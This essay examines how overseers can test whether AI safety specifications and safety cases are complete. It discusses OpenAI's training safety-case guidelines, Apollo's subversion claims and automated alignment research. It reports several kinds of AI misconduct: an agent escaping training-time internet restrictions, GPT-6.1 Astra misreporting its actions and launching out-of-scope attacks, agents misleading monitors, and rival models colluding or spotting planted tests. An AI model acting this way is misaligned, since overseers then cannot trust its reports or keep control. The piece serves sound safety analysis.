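The overseer can build such a test into the reward. The rival earns the reward only if it produces a specific behaviour that satisfies every property on the list and that she judges unacceptable. The verifier can confirm that the behaviour satisfies the properties, so she only has to judge whether it is acceptable. For the frozen sensor, the rival would earn the reward by submitting the run in which the pump keeps dosing into standing water, but not by giving a vague warning about sensor reliability.

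This rule would also exclude some real omissions. The rival can only submit behaviour that the world model can describe, so if it contains no deliveries, the rival couldn't demonstrate the chlorine gas from a mistaken delivery. The overseer would need a separate way to reward the rival for finding gaps in the world model. She must also be able to recognise the harm, so for a flaw like a repeated packet counter, the rival would also have to show an attacker reading the messages.

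Rewarding the rival model can't give it knowledge it lacks. If neither model connects frozen sensors with overdosing, the rival will search, find nothing, and lose no reward by saying so. Because of the correlated errors described above, this is more likely than one would expect from the number of available models.

The scheme also fails if both models gain from silence. Let R be the reward for naming an omission, q the chance that the overseer accepts the claim, and B whatever the rival gains if the omission stays hidden. A rival that knows of the omission, and cares only about these gains, speaks up if

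q × R > B

Ordinary arrangements can make B large. If the developers reward both models when a project is approved, the rival risks its own reward each time it reports an omission. If two models take turns as lister and rival, each may do better by overlooking the other's omissions. Two copies of one model might share an aim that an omission serves, and they could act on it without communicating. The overseer can reduce B by keeping the rival's reward separate from the project's success, and she can increase q by accepting checkable demonstrations. Neither step helps much if the rival cares about something that the overseer's rewards don't affect.

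If a rival model reports no omissions, that is only modest evidence that the list of properties is complete. Suppose the list has a 33% chance of being incomplete, and the rival would report an omission 60% of the time if there were one. If it reports nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. If the rival would report an omission just 10% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 31%.

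The overseer can estimate how often the rival reports omissions by deleting properties from good lists and checking how many of them it reports. She should make these trials look like real work, because a rival that recognises them could report every planted omission and stay silent about the real ones. The trials will also tend to overstate the rate, since she can delete only properties that somebody has already thought of.

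## Safety cases for training frontier AI models

An overseer sometimes has to approve a plan rather than a design. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused a large training run that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and restarted it on 28 August after adding new safety and security requirements. Such requirements can leave out hazards, just as a list of properties can, and the overseer has to decide before there is a finished model to test.

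### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases for decisions of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers developing a system, which includes training it.

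A safety case has a top claim, sub-claims that are meant to establish it, and evidence for each sub-claim. Suppose the top claim is that a developer's models won't secretly work against the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI engaged Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to assess four claims that could serve as the sub-claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In paraphrase:

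1. Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, don't bring it out.
3. The models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

Writing C₁ to C₄ for these claims and T for the top claim, the case depends on

C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ∧ C₄ ⇒ T

The sub-claims correspond to the list of properties in the water plant example, and the arrow represents the assumption that the list is complete. Apollo can gather evidence for each claim on the left. If it became 99% sure of each one, it could be at least 96% sure that all four were true, but that figure doesn't include any doubt about whether the list is complete.

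A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. *SmartGSN* (2024), which describes a tool for managing safety cases and similar arguments, defines the term broadly as "any knowledge gap that prevents complete or perfect confidence in the assurance case". Some defeaters cast doubt on the evidence. For example, the tests behind the second claim may have been too easy. Others cast doubt on a sub-claim directly, which can weaken other sub-claims. If the fourth claim is false, the third loses much of its support, because a lack of observed attempts means little when nobody could have observed them.

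An omitted property is a defeater of the inference from the sub-claims to the top claim. If the top claim were broadened to say that the models won't cause serious harm, all four sub-claims could still hold for a model that openly oversteps its instructions because it expects the user to be pleased. Apollo set out to address only subversion, so this gap isn't its fault, but an overseer who read the four claims as a case for safety in general would be mistaken.

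### OpenAI's guidelines

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

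The fullest account of the guidelines is by Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The documentation has to cover three layers of protection:

- **Alignment training:** reviewers and AI agents look for flawed training tasks that would reward a model for cheating, and researchers track whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.
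- **Containment:** engineers secure the isolated environments in which models run, attack them to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** automated monitors look for known kinds of misalignment, and a run pauses by itself if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

The senior leader in charge of a training run is responsible for its safety case. Another team member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond to the dissent. The case then goes to the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its contents.

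The dissent is a good idea and the closest thing here to a check for omissions. Its writer knows the system and has explicit permission to be difficult. But she can only raise hazards that occur to her, and as a colleague of the training team she probably learned about hazards from the same incidents and papers as they did. The three vetoes protect the decision from commercial pressure, but they add little to the list of hazards if all three leaders only read the same case.

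The guidelines also have a heading "Residual risk completeness". Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, so OpenAI evidently sees that an account of it can have gaps. Bu's article doesn't name anyone responsible for confirming that the account is complete. Mowshowitz, who lists the headings in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, comments on this one: "I continue to worry about the enumeration pattern." He presumably means the habit of listing risks and answering each in turn. He supports the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

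The main protection against hazards that nobody listed comes after someone discovers one. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate a safety case, OpenAI is supposed to pause every affected run. This works well when the first sign of the hazard is a minor incident.

OpenAI had a similar experience in July. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI had chosen the original evaluations and learned what they missed through ordinary use. An overseer might have suspected a gap beforehand by asking whether any evaluation ran for as long as the model would.

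In a second incident, in September, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. This incident differed from the first because any sensible safety case would already have included the claim that models in training can't reach outside services. That claim was listed but false, so OpenAI needed better evidence about whether it held, rather than a longer list of claims.

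*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A training run could therefore finish without incident and still produce a model with a dangerous tendency that appears only after release. OpenAI acknowledges this, so an overseer can ask for a separate safety case for deployment. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

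OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that developers across the industry demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, the Greek technology site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model. Starting there is sensible because monitoring is also how developers tend to discover properties they forgot to specify.

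### Errors that every reviewer misses

Dissent helps if someone who looks hard enough can find the flaw. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail in a programme where each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The paper sets aside cases where the agents sabotage the work, or where the programme fails and everyone knows it.

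The argument is that alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, and that people find many of these tasks hard to supervise. The research can therefore contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving developers confident in a model that isn't aligned.

Deciding whether a list of sub-claims is complete looks like a good example of such a task, because there is no answer key. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, a dissent that finds no gap is weak evidence that the list is complete, even if the dissent's writer was honest and competent.

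### Ten failures that people chose

Models do much better when someone has already identified the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in other models, including deception, power seeking, cheating on tasks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in groups of five on one failure at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score, and repeated the process for up to two days.

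The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls to zero if a method makes no progress on any one benchmark. For example, a method that closes half the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth scores 0. If nobody had thought of the fourth benchmark, the same method would have scored 0.5. This scoring stops an agent from neglecting any benchmark on the list, but has no effect on properties the list omits.

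The agents succeeded on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods each time while the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Even so, starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not change how well they did.

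In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is encouraging for weak overseers, because the weaker model could largely repair the stronger one once somebody had named the faults. However, the audit covered only the same ten failures.

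Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures themselves, selecting ones that researchers had studied widely and that a deployed model might plausibly show. This ruled out any failure that nobody had studied. They also propose that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents look for promising methods. The agents' success is therefore good evidence that models can fix the failures on a list, but not that they can decide what the list should include.

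The paper puts unknown and rare failures first among the ways automated alignment could go wrong, because agents have nothing to improve against when no benchmark exists. As a remedy, it suggests training a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of AI models, using only information available about the current generation.

Forecasting failures would test how well a model can list the properties a specification must cover, because its forecasts could be checked against failures discovered later. For example, a model given only the information OpenAI had before July 2026 could try to predict the failures that appeared during internal use. Each model generation would supply only a few cases, and a forecast of a failure that nobody ever discovered would count as wrong. But unlike most tests of model-written lists, this one would reward a model for naming a failure before people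 knew about it.

### Models that look for defeaters

A model can help with a safety case by attacking one that people wrote. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 was asked to identify defeaters in assurance cases for real systems and to create new ones. An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but may concern security or reliability as well as safety. The results were promising enough for the researchers to recommend the approach. GPT-3.5 is very old by now, so the results are best read as a sign that the task suits language models at all.

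The natural measure is the share of known defeaters that the model finds, but a single percentage can hide the most important result here, which is whether the model finds hazards that the safety case omits. Suppose experts have recorded 20 defeaters for a case, of which 17 attack its evidence or sub-claims and three point to omitted hazards. A model that finds all 17 but none of the three scores 85%, even though it has found no omitted hazards. Experimenters could easily report the two shares separately.

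Defeaters of the first sort are easier to find because the model can start from a claim stated in the case. Given the claim that monitors catch misbehaviour in time, a model can identify problems such as false alarms, slow responses and sleeping staff. It has no such starting point for finding a missing sub-claim. The same difference appeared in hazard analysis, where models filled the cells of a grid well but could leave a whole command out of the diagram.

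Somebody must then judge the defeaters, and researchers have begun to automate this step too (*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, 2026). Automated grading would save a lot of time, but a grader that favours familiar-looking defeaters might reject the unusual one the overseer needed. According to *SmartGSN*, other researchers have had GPT-4 generate entire safety cases. If one model wrote the case, generated the defeaters and graded them, it could miss the same hazard at every stage.

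In OpenAI's process, a model would probably be most useful as an additional writer of dissents. The human dissenter would write hers first, so that the model's dissent doesn't narrow what she looks for, and the training team would have to answer both.

### Would a model disclose a hazard it knows about?

All of this assumes that the model mentions the hazards it is aware of. More generally, a model may know something that doesn't show up in its answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem and asked how to train a model to report such knowledge when people can't check the answers themselves.

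In the main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a model guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the picture may still show the diamond after it has gone, and the model may know this. People could train the model to answer questions, using cases in which they are sure of the truth. The model would score perfectly in training whether it reported what it knows or what a person would conclude from the picture. These answers differ only when the person is wrong, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases.

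The same thing could happen with lists of hazards. Suppose a developer rewards a model for each hazard that reviewers accept. A model could do well by naming every hazard it knows, or by naming only those that reviewers are likely to recognise. A model that does the latter may do better, since reviewers will reject some real hazards that they don't understand. That model would omit hazards even though it had no dangerous design to protect. Chen and colleagues class eliciting latent knowledge as hard to supervise, unlike the ten failures their agents worked on.

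The closest current evidence concerns whether models report their own actions honestly. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

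Digital Trends adds, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, that the model had become better at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI still has to investigate what caused the regression. OpenAI deserves credit for catching the problem in its tests and giving up a launch. But developers can check a model's report of its past actions against a log, and they have no log of the hazards it has thought of, so it would be much harder to catch a model hiding some of those hazards.

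A model under pressure to finish a task may gain by exaggerating what it has done, but this does not imply that it would also hide hazards. A model whose only task is to find hazards gains nothing by hiding them. The risk of concealment is greatest when a model needs approval for its own plan.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence about that situation. Before training anything, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitor decided whether to approve the method. A second monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper left out an important detail. Of 1,601 methods, the researchers flagged 39 for cheating, and in eight of those the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard.

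Eight in 1,601 is about 0.5%, which is low for a single proposal. Over 100 proposals at that rate, the chance of at least one such attempt is about 39%. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers counted only the attempts they caught, and they say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor could also compare the paper with the code, whereas an overseer who receives a list of hazards has nothing similar to check it against.

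Findings about whether a model stays within its authorised scope can depend on who runs the tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better at this than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when the UK's AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra carried out attacks outside the scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off in these exercises, and the model may have detected that they were simulations. The two results can both be accurate, but a safety case that cited only OpenAI's would look much stronger than one that cited both.

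In some of those runs, Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, sometimes on the grounds that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Its instructions had said that anything not listed was out of scope. A model that treats anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed is poorly suited to listing the properties a specification must cover, and an incomplete list would also restrain it less.

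A model's written reasoning is the closest thing to a record of what it knows. The Business Standard article *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a report by the news site Axios that some unreleased models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or of producing misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. The sources are unnamed, and nobody outside the companies seems to have confirmed the report. If it is right, it is a defeater for the fourth claim that Apollo is assessing, and would also remove much of the support for the third.
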